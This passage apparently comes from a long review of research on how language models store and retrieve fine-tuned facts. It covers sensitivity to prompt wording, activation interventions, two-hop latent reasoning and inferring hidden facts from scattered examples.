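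The success on the list form shows only narrow transfer, because "- Capital of X:" differs from the practiced "Capital of X:" only by the hyphen in front. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no pair of adjacent tokens with any practiced form, and the five-form model usually failed on them. On "The city that is the capital of X is", it did slightly worse than the statement-only model. Practice therefore taught the model to answer requests much like those it had seen, rather than reasonable requests in general.

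Training the statement-only model for longer did not help. After four times as many updates, it still scored 0.0% on the list form in every run and only 4.5% on "The capital of X:". It also scored 0.0% on the list form when trained at a fifth of the learning rate until it knew the trained form about as well as before. Both results count against the idea that the model failed because it had learned the facts too weakly.

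The pattern also held for other kinds of fact. When Pythia-410M learned five kinds of fact together, the statement-only model answered list requests correctly 0.4% of the time for currencies, 3.8% for populations and 0.1% for founders of organizations. The five-form model scored about 99% on all three. Birth years were a partial exception. The statement-only model scored 34.4% on them and the five-form model 98.2%, because the models were more likely to produce a year after a colon.

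### The last words of the request

The failing forms might seem to have little in common, since one is a list entry and another is a full English phrase. Jang and colleagues found that the words immediately before the answer mattered most. They wrote sixteen request forms in advance and counted how many of the final tokens of "The capital of X is" each one repeated just before the answer. These are some of the statement-only model's scores:

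| Final words shared with the training sentence | Request | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | - Capital of X: | 0.0% |
| is | X's capital is | 3.9% |
| X is | The capital in X is | 89.1% |
| X is | The chief city in X is | 8.5% |
| of X is | - Capital of X is | 94.8% |
| of X is | The seat of government of X is | 35.9% |
| capital of X is | So the capital of X is | 99.2% |

Average accuracy was 2% with one shared token, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Changing only the colon in the list form to "is" raised its score from 0.0% to 94.8%. Forms without the word "capital" did much worse than others with the same ending.

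Text further from the answer had almost no influence. When Jang and colleagues put an unrelated 30-token passage before each of four requests, the statement-only model still failed on the two that ended in a colon and still succeeded on the two that ended in "is".

*User as Engram* (2026) describes a method for storing facts about a user through small edits to a model's parameters, and it reports a similar dependence on endings. A fact stored under one phrasing was the model's top answer for about half of the paraphrases, mainly those that ended in the same tokens. This is limited support, because the test was much smaller, with only four facts, and the method ties each fact to a particular trigger phrase by design.

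### Practice with wrong answers and with currencies

If the first stage teaches a model how to respond to a form, the facts used for practice shouldn't need to be true or even to concern capitals. Jang and colleagues varied the first stage to test this and kept the second stage the same:

| Practice in the first stage | List form | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
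| Other capitals, five forms | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Other capitals, all wrong | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

The third condition paired every country with another country's capital. A model can't have learned any of the tested answers from these pairs, yet its score on the list form rose from zero to almost two thirds. Training on currencies raised the score even more. The wrong capitals appeared only in the form "Capital of A: B.", while the currencies appeared in two forms and the correct capitals in five. The amount of text also differed, so these results don't show that wrong answers are worse practice than right ones.

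A little practice with the five forms raised accuracy on capitals that had not appeared in them. In a further experiment, the first stage contained only statements, and a fraction of the new capitals, including none of the 300 tested, appeared in the five forms during the second stage. With 1% of the new facts in the five forms, or about ten countries, accuracy on the tested capitals rose to 12.2% for the list form and 50.8% for "The capital of X:". With 20%, it was 74.4% and 88.0%.

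Rewording the facts as other statements helped far less. When 5% of the new capitals appeared in paraphrases such as "X's capital is", the list score reached only 0.3%, compared with 38.1% when the same fraction appeared in the five forms. Varied wording is therefore not enough unless it includes endings close to those in the test. The varied biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment helped in a different way. They led the model to associate each detail with the person's name, and later fine-tuning supplied the question format. In both experiments, training on some people or countries changed how well models could retrieve facts about others.

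### Swapping the context state

Because the end of the request was so important, Jang and colleagues examined the model's activation at the last position of the prompt, just before it produces the answer. They call this activation the context state. At each layer, it is a list of numbers that later layers combine with the activations at earlier positions to choose the next token.

In the first intervention, they gave the statement-only model a list request and replaced its context state at an early layer with the one the same model produced after "The capital of X is". They changed no other activations directly. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap, which put the list request's state into the trained request, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect, and neither did substituting a random state of the same size.

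The obvious worry is that the transplanted state already contained the capital. To check, the experimenters took replacement states from other requests. These are the resulting scores on the list form, for swaps at two of the model's 24 layers:

| Request that supplied the state | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is, same country | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| The capital of X is, different country | 95.1% | 70.1% |
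| The currency of X is | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| The population of X is | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| The weather today is | 73.4% | 1.8% |

When the swapped-in internal state came from a prompt about a different country, the model usually still named the capital of the country in its own prompt, not the other country's capital. So the swap did not supply the fact, which must already have been in the weights in some form that the later layers could use. This is the experiment's best evidence that the statement-only model had learned the capitals but failed to retrieve them.

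The swap is weaker evidence about how retrieval works. At the very bottom of the network, replacing the context state is equivalent to replacing the colon with the word "is", which the experimenters already knew worked. Even at layer 4, a state taken from a sentence about the weather restored most of the accuracy, so much of the effect there comes from the last word. In the Pythia model, the swap did not require a state from a request that named a country until layer 6. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, a state from the weather sentence worked at every layer tested.

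Other researchers have found related signs that models store facts they don't use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) moved a model's representation of an entity from one layer to another. With the most effective layers, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two-step biomedical questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) studies the same position as Jang and colleagues and also tries to separate the content of an answer from the signals that direct its retrieval.

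### One direction for every country

The second intervention used less information than a whole context state. Jang and colleagues compared the states after "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", in which neither the word "capital" nor any capital appears. Averaged over countries $c$, the difference gives one direction in the space of activations:

$$u = \text{average over } c \text{ of } \big[\,h(\text{The value of } c \text{ is}) - h(\text{The value of } c\text{:})\,\big]$$

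Here $h$ is the context state at a chosen layer. They then added this direction to the state of each failing request $q$,

$$h(q, c) \;\longrightarrow\; h(q, c) + k\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

where the length $k$ depends on the request form but not on the country. This raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1% on the list form and from 2.4% to 98.3% on "The capital of X:".

A vector that is the same for all 300 countries can't specify which capital belongs to which country. The model still produced the right capital in most cases, so the information that distinguishes the capitals must come from elsewhere in the network. A direction computed from birth-year requests worked almost as well for capitals (91.0%), and a direction computed from capital requests worked almost as well for birth years.

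In Pythia, the direction was nearly the whole explanation. When the experimenters removed it from the average difference between the trained form's state and the list form's state, adding the remainder brought the list score to only 1.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the remainder still brought the score to 94.4%. But Qwen already answered 60.3% of list requests without intervention, and it apparently had other ways of handling the form.

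Jang and colleagues report the direction's effect on two forms of request about capitals, both ending in a colon. The direction is the difference between a colon and "is", so it is well suited to these requests. It might do nothing for "X's capital is", which already ends in "is" and which the statement-only model also failed.

### Shifting the state only during training

The first two interventions acted on a model that had finished learning. The third changed the context state while the statement-only model was learning the new capitals, but not during the test.

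The training sentences stayed the same. When the model was about to predict the capital after "The capital of X is", the experimenters added a vector $d_f$ to its context state. For each line they chose $f$ at random from the list form, the form "Capital of A:", the question form and no shift. The vector was the average difference between the state for form $f$ and the state for the ordinary statement, calculated on the countries from the first stage. Roughly, training then raised $p(Y \mid h + d_f)$ instead of $p(Y \mid h)$. This trained the model to produce each capital from states that resembled other requests, though the training text never stated the new facts in those forms.

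They tested the model on "The capital of X:", whose own state they had not used to compute the shifts:

| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift toward other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

Accuracy on the trained form stayed above 99% throughout. Random shifts of the same size also helped, especially in Qwen, perhaps because they kept the model from relying on one precise state. In Pythia-410M, the targeted shift also worked better than writing 5% of the new facts in the five forms, which gave 71.8% on this request. However, the test form is similar to the forms from which the shifts were derived, and all of them end in a colon.

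This result complicates the distinction between learning a fact and learning to retrieve it. Training can change one while leaving the other almost untouched, but how the model stored the capital still depended on the circumstances in which it learned it. The model learned to produce the capital given the country and a certain kind of context state, and later requests succeeded if they led to a similar state.

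The same account would explain why practice in the first stage helps. In the statement-only model, the context states for the list form and the trained form were similar in early layers but became less so in later ones. In the five-form model they stayed much more similar. A capital learned from one form would then be available from the others because the model represents the requests similarly by the time it has to answer. The similarity measurements show only a correlation, but the training-time shift is causal evidence that the state during learning affects later retrieval.

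All eight requests name the country and ask for the capital, so the results are not direct evidence about the reversal curse. Nothing in the experiment suggests that changing the context state would let a model name the country when given the capital.

### Facts that varied little across templates

Differences in phrasing had a much smaller effect in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether facts a model had learned in English became available in Persian. The 572-million-parameter model trained on English and then on about 60 billion tokens of mostly Persian web text. One version's training text left out every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 real facts. Little knowledge carried over from English to Persian in this version. It scored 32.4% on a multiple-choice test in Persian, compared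 with 46.6% for the model that trained on the full Persian text and 26.0% for one that had seen no Persian.

Within Persian, however, the choice of sentence made little difference. A native speaker wrote five fill-in-the-blank statements for each type of fact, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the five was at most 5.2 percentage points for any of the seven models tested. In the invented-capitals experiment, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 99.5%.

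Each invented capital appeared about eleven times in the training data, always in the same sentence pattern, whereas the subjects of Oji and colleagues' better-known facts were mentioned a median of about 35,000 times in the Persian text and 196,000 times in the English. Web pages presumably worded many of these facts in varied ways, so the model could have learned to respond to several forms of request along with the fact.

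Scoring differed just as much. The Pythia models had to generate the capital. Oji and colleagues inserted each of five candidate answers into the sentence and counted the one that made the whole sentence most probable, after adjusting for length, as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A model could pass this test while giving the correct answer a tiny probability, as long as the other four candidates were even less likely.

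The two experiments differ in both training and scoring, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes to the contrast. Jang and colleagues also tried a more lenient measure, which ranked the correct capital against all 2,000 candidates. In two newly generated sets of countries, the five-form model still led the statement-only model by 97 and 89 points on the list form. But ranking first among 2,000 candidates is far harder than ranking first among five, and they did not report results for a five-way choice.

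The small spread between templates in Persian is also weak evidence that wording made little difference. Most of the models scored only a little above the 26% floor, which leaves limited room for templates to differ. A model could also average about the same on two templates while getting different facts right in each. All five templates were statements, like the group of similar sentences on which the statement-only Pythia model also did consistently well.

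The gap widened when Oji and colleagues changed the format as well as the wording. In Persian, the model trained on the full Persian text averaged 46.2% on statements but 36.4% on questions. In English, its scores for the two formats were almost the same. The comparison gives some support to the view that wording matters less than format, though a difference of about ten points is small compared with the sharp drop on the list form.

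### Model size and natural text

Jang and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and size alone doesn't predict how severe the failure is. After statement-only training, Pythia-1.4B answered 4.0% of list requests and Llama-3.2-1B answered 4.8%, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3%. Qwen's original training may have included more text in such formats. Instruction-tuned models have been trained on many forms of request before they are taught a new fact, which, on Jang and colleagues' account, should make simple changes of wording less of an obstacle.

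Larger models still depend on format. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of 20 to 4,000 facts in several formats, including question-answer pairs, encyclopedia-style articles and worked reasoning. They used only test items that the models could answer reliably when the prompt contained the information. Accuracy tended to be highest when the test resembled the training format. Training on question-answer pairs also helped the models fill gaps in articles, but training on articles did not help them as much with answering questions. Both models showed the same pattern. These formats differ far more than a colon differs from "is", so the results don't show whether Gemini would have failed on the list form.

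The other main limit is that the training text was artificial. Every new fact in Jang and colleagues' second stage was one short sentence with the answer at the end, so the experimenters could identify a single position at which to intervene. In an ordinary document, a capital may come up in the middle of a sentence, several sentences after the country's name, or in a passage about something else. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from such text may involve other mechanisms. A failure to retrieve a fact learned this way may also have a different cause.

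## Reciting an invented fact and reasoning with it

A model that can state a fact in several phrasings may still fail to draw conclusions from it. O'Neill and colleagues tested each of their invented facts, such as the one about Zorvathine, the metal that melts when cooled, with five types of question:

| Type | What the question asks | Answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | When Zorvathine changes between solid and liquid | It turns liquid below −10 °C |
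| Paraphrase | What becomes of the metal at temperatures under −10 °C | It turns liquid |
| Application | How to liquefy a solid piece of it | Chill it to below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a container made of it could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid | No, because the nitrogen is cold enough to melt it |
| Counterfactual | How its reaction to cooling differs from that of ordinary metals | It melts |

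Recall and paraphrase questions ask for the fact itself. Application questions ask the model to act on the fact, and composition questions ask it to combine the fact with something it learned elsewhere. Counterfactual questions mention the ordinary rule that the fact contradicts.

### Repeated statements and varied examples

The experimenters taught each fact to Qwen3 models in one of two ways. Repeated-statement training used a single sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in a concrete scenario, and contrasts with the ordinary rule.

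Models trained on repeated statements of a fact scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading, which accepts a bare statement of the fact, than under strict grading, compared with 3 to 4 points higher for models trained on varied examples. These ranges held for a 4-billion-parameter model under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and for an 8-billion-parameter model under LoRA. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as long did not consistently improve accuracy on application, composition or counterfactual questions.

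Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, so the model might have learned conclusions like those in the test. To check, O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts, none of which spelled out consequences. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the reduction did not depend on training with consequences.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. The gap would also shrink if a model stopped reciting the fact in reply to questions it couldn't answer. Conversely, training repeatedly on one sentence may teach a model to produce that sentence whatever the question, even if it could otherwise have used the fact.

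### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model twenty facts one after another, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts with strict grading. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught every fact with repeated statements, and 46% when they had taught every fact with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

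It would be natural to conclude that varied examples store a fact more durably, but a further experiment suggests otherwise. The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, and chose the training data for the first fact and for the later ones independently. These are the strict scores on the first fact:

| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
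| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference to the score, but the data for the later facts changed it by an average of 37.6 points. Repetition therefore doesn't seem to make a fact permanently unusable, although the overall score doesn't distinguish reasoning with the fact from only recalling it.

The wrong answers also suggest that the model tends to recite. In the twenty-fact sequences with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. More than two thirds of its answers in these cases contained material from a fact it had learned later. Yet the forgotten fact's sentence typically kept 69% of its gain in log-probability from training.

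The size of the weight changes may also explain part of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 training steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps spread over varied examples, and that larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. They did not control for this. Varied training also lowered the model's average score on a set of general questions, from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts.

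### Syllogisms and the nonsense-word hierarchy

When O'Neill and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, they supplied only the relevant one, so the model didn't have to pick it out from others. Lampinen and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison between fine-tuning and in-context learning. As in their reversal test, they either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the whole set in its prompt, except that for the largest datasets they put in only an eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with very long prompts.

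One dataset contained 69 syllogisms in nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test named yomp and troff and compared the probabilities the model gave to six statements about them. The correct statement was "All troff are yomp." The fine-tuned model did better than chance, but the model with the syllogisms in its prompt did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have taught only an association: two "all" statements with a shared term make a third more likely. That association gives the right answer here but not for most syllogisms, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

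In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) found similarly partial success with relations such as "less than". They trained only the vectors that represent new tokens, using statements such as a < b and b < c, and then asked how a and c were related. The models mostly did better than chance but were not consistently right on individual questions.

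Lampinen and colleagues ran a richer test with an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, in which "gruds" correspond to dogs, "abmes" to mammals and "rony" to warm-blooded. A model that learns that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony. The wrong answers were true of other things in the hierarchy, so the model couldn't rule them out by their wording. Putting the documents in the prompt again helped more than fine-tuning on them, especially for syllogisms and reversals.

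Fine-tuning worked better when the training data included inferences written by a model. The researchers gave a model the full dataset, asked it to list the consequences of each document, and added its answers to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set often outperformed putting the original documents in the prompt. But the added text could contain the conclusions being tested. If the training data states that "gruds are rony", for example, the fine-tuned model doesn't have to infer it. The gain therefore shows that a model can do the reasoning while preparing the training data, but not that fine-tuning made the model better at inference.

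One group of syllogism questions remained hard, those about held-out categories. For these, the training documents stated only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything that followed from it. Other syllogism questions were about categories with several known properties, any of which might hint at the answer. Putting the documents in the prompt barely helped with the held-out categories, so the difficulty was not specific to fine-tuning. The nonsense words may have contributed, since in-context learning also got much worse when nonsense words replaced the celebrity names in the reversal test.

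### Two-step questions without written steps

Many questions require a model to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. Such a two-hop question follows a chain

$$e_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} e_2 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} e_3$$

in which the question names $e_1$ and the two relations, and the answer is $e_3$. The middle item, $e_2$, is the bridge entity. If the model writes down the bridge entity first, the second step becomes an ordinary question about something in its prompt. To test out-of-context inference, experimenters therefore require an immediate answer.

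Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 chains of two facts, a person's spouse and that spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, and the two facts in a chain never appeared in the same document. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks where the first person's spouse was born. It was answered both with and without written steps so that the models could learn the task.

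The test used the other 243 chains. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could generally combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct city no higher probability than a random one.

Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of fixing this, and neither worked. A transformer applies its layers in order, so the first lookup has to happen in an earlier layer than the second. They therefore trained the marriages into the first part of the network and the birthplaces into a later part. Separately, they added a term to the loss that encouraged the model to represent the bridge entity partway through its computation.

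The models did better than chance when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document. The same-document result is ambiguous, because a document that mentions Russ before Showing can teach a model to link the two directly, without using Hay.

Models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favorite language, without Scala being named. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered correctly about 20% of the time without writing out intermediate steps, compared with about 65% when asked directly about the real entity. No training document could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts.

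### Extractive structures

Balesni and colleagues based this mixed test on one from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), a study of how the open model OLMo-7b combines a new fact with an old one. In one dataset, the new fact was the first step. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and was tested on whether it would say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In the other dataset, the new fact was the second step. The model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

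Feng and colleagues attribute success to three groups of components in the network that work together, which they call an extractive structure. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components turn the question into activations that retrieve the stored fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved information into an answer. The upstream and downstream components exist before fine-tuning.

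If this is right, the location of a new fact should affect how the model can use it. A first-step fact has to be in early layers, so that later ones can look up the language of Tokyo. A second-step fact has to be in late layers, after the model has worked out that the temple is in Tokyo. Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the model's 32 layers during fine-tuning. They measured the average position of the correct answer in a ranking of the candidates, where 0 is best:

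| Layers frozen | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in the first three conditions. Two models can therefore recite a fact equally well but differ greatly in what they can infer from it, even after training on the same text.

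Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires extractive structures when it trains on an implication of a fact it has already learned. The model can use the stored fact to predict the text, so training strengthens the components that do this. To test the idea, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If John Doe daxes Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wugs the tiger. They trained the model on a set of such facts and implications, then on dax facts about new people. The model inferred the matching wug statements much better when the facts in the first set had come before their implications, or been mixed with them, than when the implications had come first. It still improved slightly when the implications came first, so some other mechanism must also contribute.

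They also tried moving the new ability between models by adding and subtracting weights:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + \big(W_{F,\,\text{Impl}} - W_{F}\big)$$

Training a model on one set of dax facts gives weights $W_F$, and further training on their implications gives $W_{F,\,\text{Impl}}$. A copy that learned different facts about the same people has weights $W_{F'}$. Adding $W_{F,\,\text{Impl}} - W_F$ to $W_{F'}$ improved the copy's average rank on the implications of its own facts from 9.13 to 1.13. A control graft from a model that had learned only the implications gave an average rank of 8.38. The difference in weights apparently contained a procedure for getting from a city to its animal, which also worked for facts the original model had never learned.

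These results are easier to get than correct answers, because a model can rank the right candidate near the top without producing it. The inferences also appeared only at certain learning rates.

Experiments with small models trained from scratch suggest that models need practice using a fact as the second step of a two-hop question. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer model on many invented facts, but used only some of them in two-hop training questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from this practiced group, even when the first did not. When the second fact came from the other group, its accuracy stayed near chance. The lower layers correctly identified the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop. But training on single facts had mostly taught the upper layers to turn answers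 the lower layers had already found into output words, so they could not look up the second fact.

Zhang and Chen (2026) likewise found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that a standard transformer could answer almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example.

This may explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Hay's birthplace was never the second step of a training question, whereas ordinary text often refers to a programming language indirectly and then mentions its creator. But OLMo-7b had some success using a new fact as the second step, so the strict rule found in small models doesn't hold for every pretrained model.

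### Newer models and familiar facts

Newer models are much better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. Testing this is hard because a model may answer correctly without combining anything. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might correctly say the United States just because her name and the country often appear together.

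Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reduced this problem by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, but in some tests a fixed string of numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, which gave them more computation without written reasoning.

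| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, with added numbers | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without added numbers | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with added numbers | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% probability that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the model's scores.

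These scores don't show that newer models can combine fine-tuned facts equally well. The atomic number of technetium appears in many contexts in pretraining data, often alongside other information about the element, while a fine-tuned fact may appear only in a few dozen similar texts.

### Variety and what the model already knows

In the Zorvathine experiments, O'Neill and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed only the training data. They could therefore show that varied training data matters, but not that it matters more than the content of a fact.

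Other work also suggests that variety helps. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies made facts much easier to extract. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, a 2025 theoretical paper, proves that in a very simple model, fine-tuning can make facts from pretraining available, including ones it doesn't revisit, if it covers enough of the ways the original text expressed the relation.

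For two-hop questions, however, what the model already knows seems to matter more than varied phrasing. Models failed on the fully invented chains even with 30 phrasings of each fact, but partly succeeded on the mixed chains without any paraphrases. In preliminary experiments, Balesni and colleagues found that paraphrasing, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data did not explain the difference.

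Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this more directly by training models on altered facts about real entities. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were each trained on every new fact and six paraphrases of it. They recalled at least 97% of the new facts but correctly answered only 30% of two-hop questions, such as naming the head of state of a person's country after training on the fact that the person is now a citizen of Japan. When the training also included practice questions and reasoning written by another model, they answered 27 to 34% correctly. The original models had correctly answered 51 to 54% of the same kind of question using facts from their original training.

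After training on paraphrases, the models did well (81 to 89%) on two-hop questions where the new fact was the last step, so that the answer was the word they had learned to produce. They had learned from the varied wording to say "Japan", but not to use Japan as the starting point for a second lookup.

Shi found evidence of this in the activations at the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. Fine-tuning did not move these activations closer to the original model's activations for "Japan". Replacing them with the original model's "Japan" activations raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on an unfinished-sentence version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second lookup still worked when it received the right input.

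The proposed remedy trains the model to produce that input itself. It adds this term to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the activation at layer $t$ at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A further term keeps the activations for other people's countries unchanged. Trained with both terms and no two-hop examples, the three models answered 62 to 71% of the two-hop questions. On a version of Balesni and colleagues' mixed test, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 17 to 49%.

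This method needs a bridge entity that the model could already represent before fine-tuning, as it could Japan. The original model has no suitable activation to copy for an entity such as Hay, whom the model knows only from fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, a 2026 study of which facts support further inferences, also found that a model's representations before fine-tuning predicted generalization better than its recall afterwards did.

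## Inferring a hidden city or function from scattered examples

In the experiments described so far, the training text stated each new fact. *Connecting the Dots* instead fine-tuned models on only indirect evidence, such as distances between an unnamed city and known ones, with thousands of pieces in all, and then asked the models to name the city.

### The formal setup and the five tasks

Let $z$ be a latent fact, such as "City 50337 is Paris". One procedure, $\varphi_T$, uses $z$ to generate training documents, and a different one, $\varphi_E$, uses it to generate test questions:

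$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad q_1, \dots, q_m \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model should do well on them only if it has learned $z$. The test prompts contain none of the training documents. The paper calls successfully inferring $z$ under these conditions inductive out-of-context reasoning.

Using two generators rules out success by interpolation alone. A model trained on the distances from City 50337 to 500 other cities might interpolate the distance to another city without having identified City 50337 as Paris, but it can't answer a question about the local food that way.

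The experimenters built five tasks of this kind:

| Task | Latent fact | One training example | One test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Its distance from Sydney | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Functions | f(x) is x/3, rounded down | f(19) is 6 | What function does f compute? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One flip | How likely is heads? |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is the value of X2? |
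| Mixture of functions | The outputs come from x − 1 or 3x | Three inputs and outputs of one of the two | Which functions could have produced the outputs? |

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks, GPT-4 on all except the functions, and two sizes of Llama 3 on parity.

### Locating City 50337

Three distances are enough to identify Paris. Paris is about 11,650 km from Santiago and 16,960 km from Sydney. The points at each of these distances form a circle on the globe, and the two circles cross only at Paris and at a spot in the Atlantic west of Scotland. Paris is about 6,000 km from Kinshasa and the Atlantic spot is about 7,300 km from it, so the distance to Kinshasa shows which of the two is correct.

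The real training data were noisier. The experimenters added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't simply match distances it had memorized. One of their examples puts City 50337 at 11,800 km from Santiago. They also left out all known cities within 2,000 km, which would have given the location away. With many noisy distances $d_i$ from cities at known positions $u_i$, written as unit vectors from the center of the Earth, a statistician would look for the position $x$ that fits them best:

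$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_i \big(d_i - R \arccos(u_i \cdot x)\big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the Earth's radius. Next-token training never sets this problem explicitly. It only rewards the model for predicting each distance.

Each hidden place had 5,045 training examples. Most were questions about its distance or compass direction to one of 500 known cities, with five phrasings of each question. The full set of 25,225 examples covered Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The experimenters trained ten GPT-3.5 models on one pass through such data, with different code numbers for each model.

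The models predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They did worse on cities closer than 2,000 km, since training had never required them to predict such short distances. They correctly named the city behind a code 56% of the time. With five cities, the baseline from asking about randomly chosen codes can't average more than 20%, so a general tendency to answer "Paris" doesn't explain the result.

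Other questions required a further step. When the models had to choose a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from countries near the right one, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%. To do this, a model has to connect the code to France and France to boeuf bourguignon without writing anything in between. Models usually failed at this kind of two-step inference when both facts were new.

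The choice of famous cities made the task easier. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The models apparently combined the distances with a strong bias toward well-known cities from their original training.

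### Defining, inverting and combining functions

In the function task, each training example was a short Python program that printed a function's output for one whole number between −99 and 98. The 19 functions had random six-letter names and included x + 14, the remainder after division by 2, and −5x + 3. Each pairing of a function with an input appeared about 13 times among 96,000 examples.

GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, though no training example contained one. It could also invert them. Given that f(n) = −76, a model that had learned f as x − 1 could answer that n is −75, although in training it had only predicted outputs from inputs. GPT-3.5 had more trouble defining functions that both multiply and add.

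Combining two functions was harder still. The experimenters included combinations of eight of the functions in the training data and tested the models on combinations of the others. The models beat the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs, but by only 6% when feeding one function's output into another.

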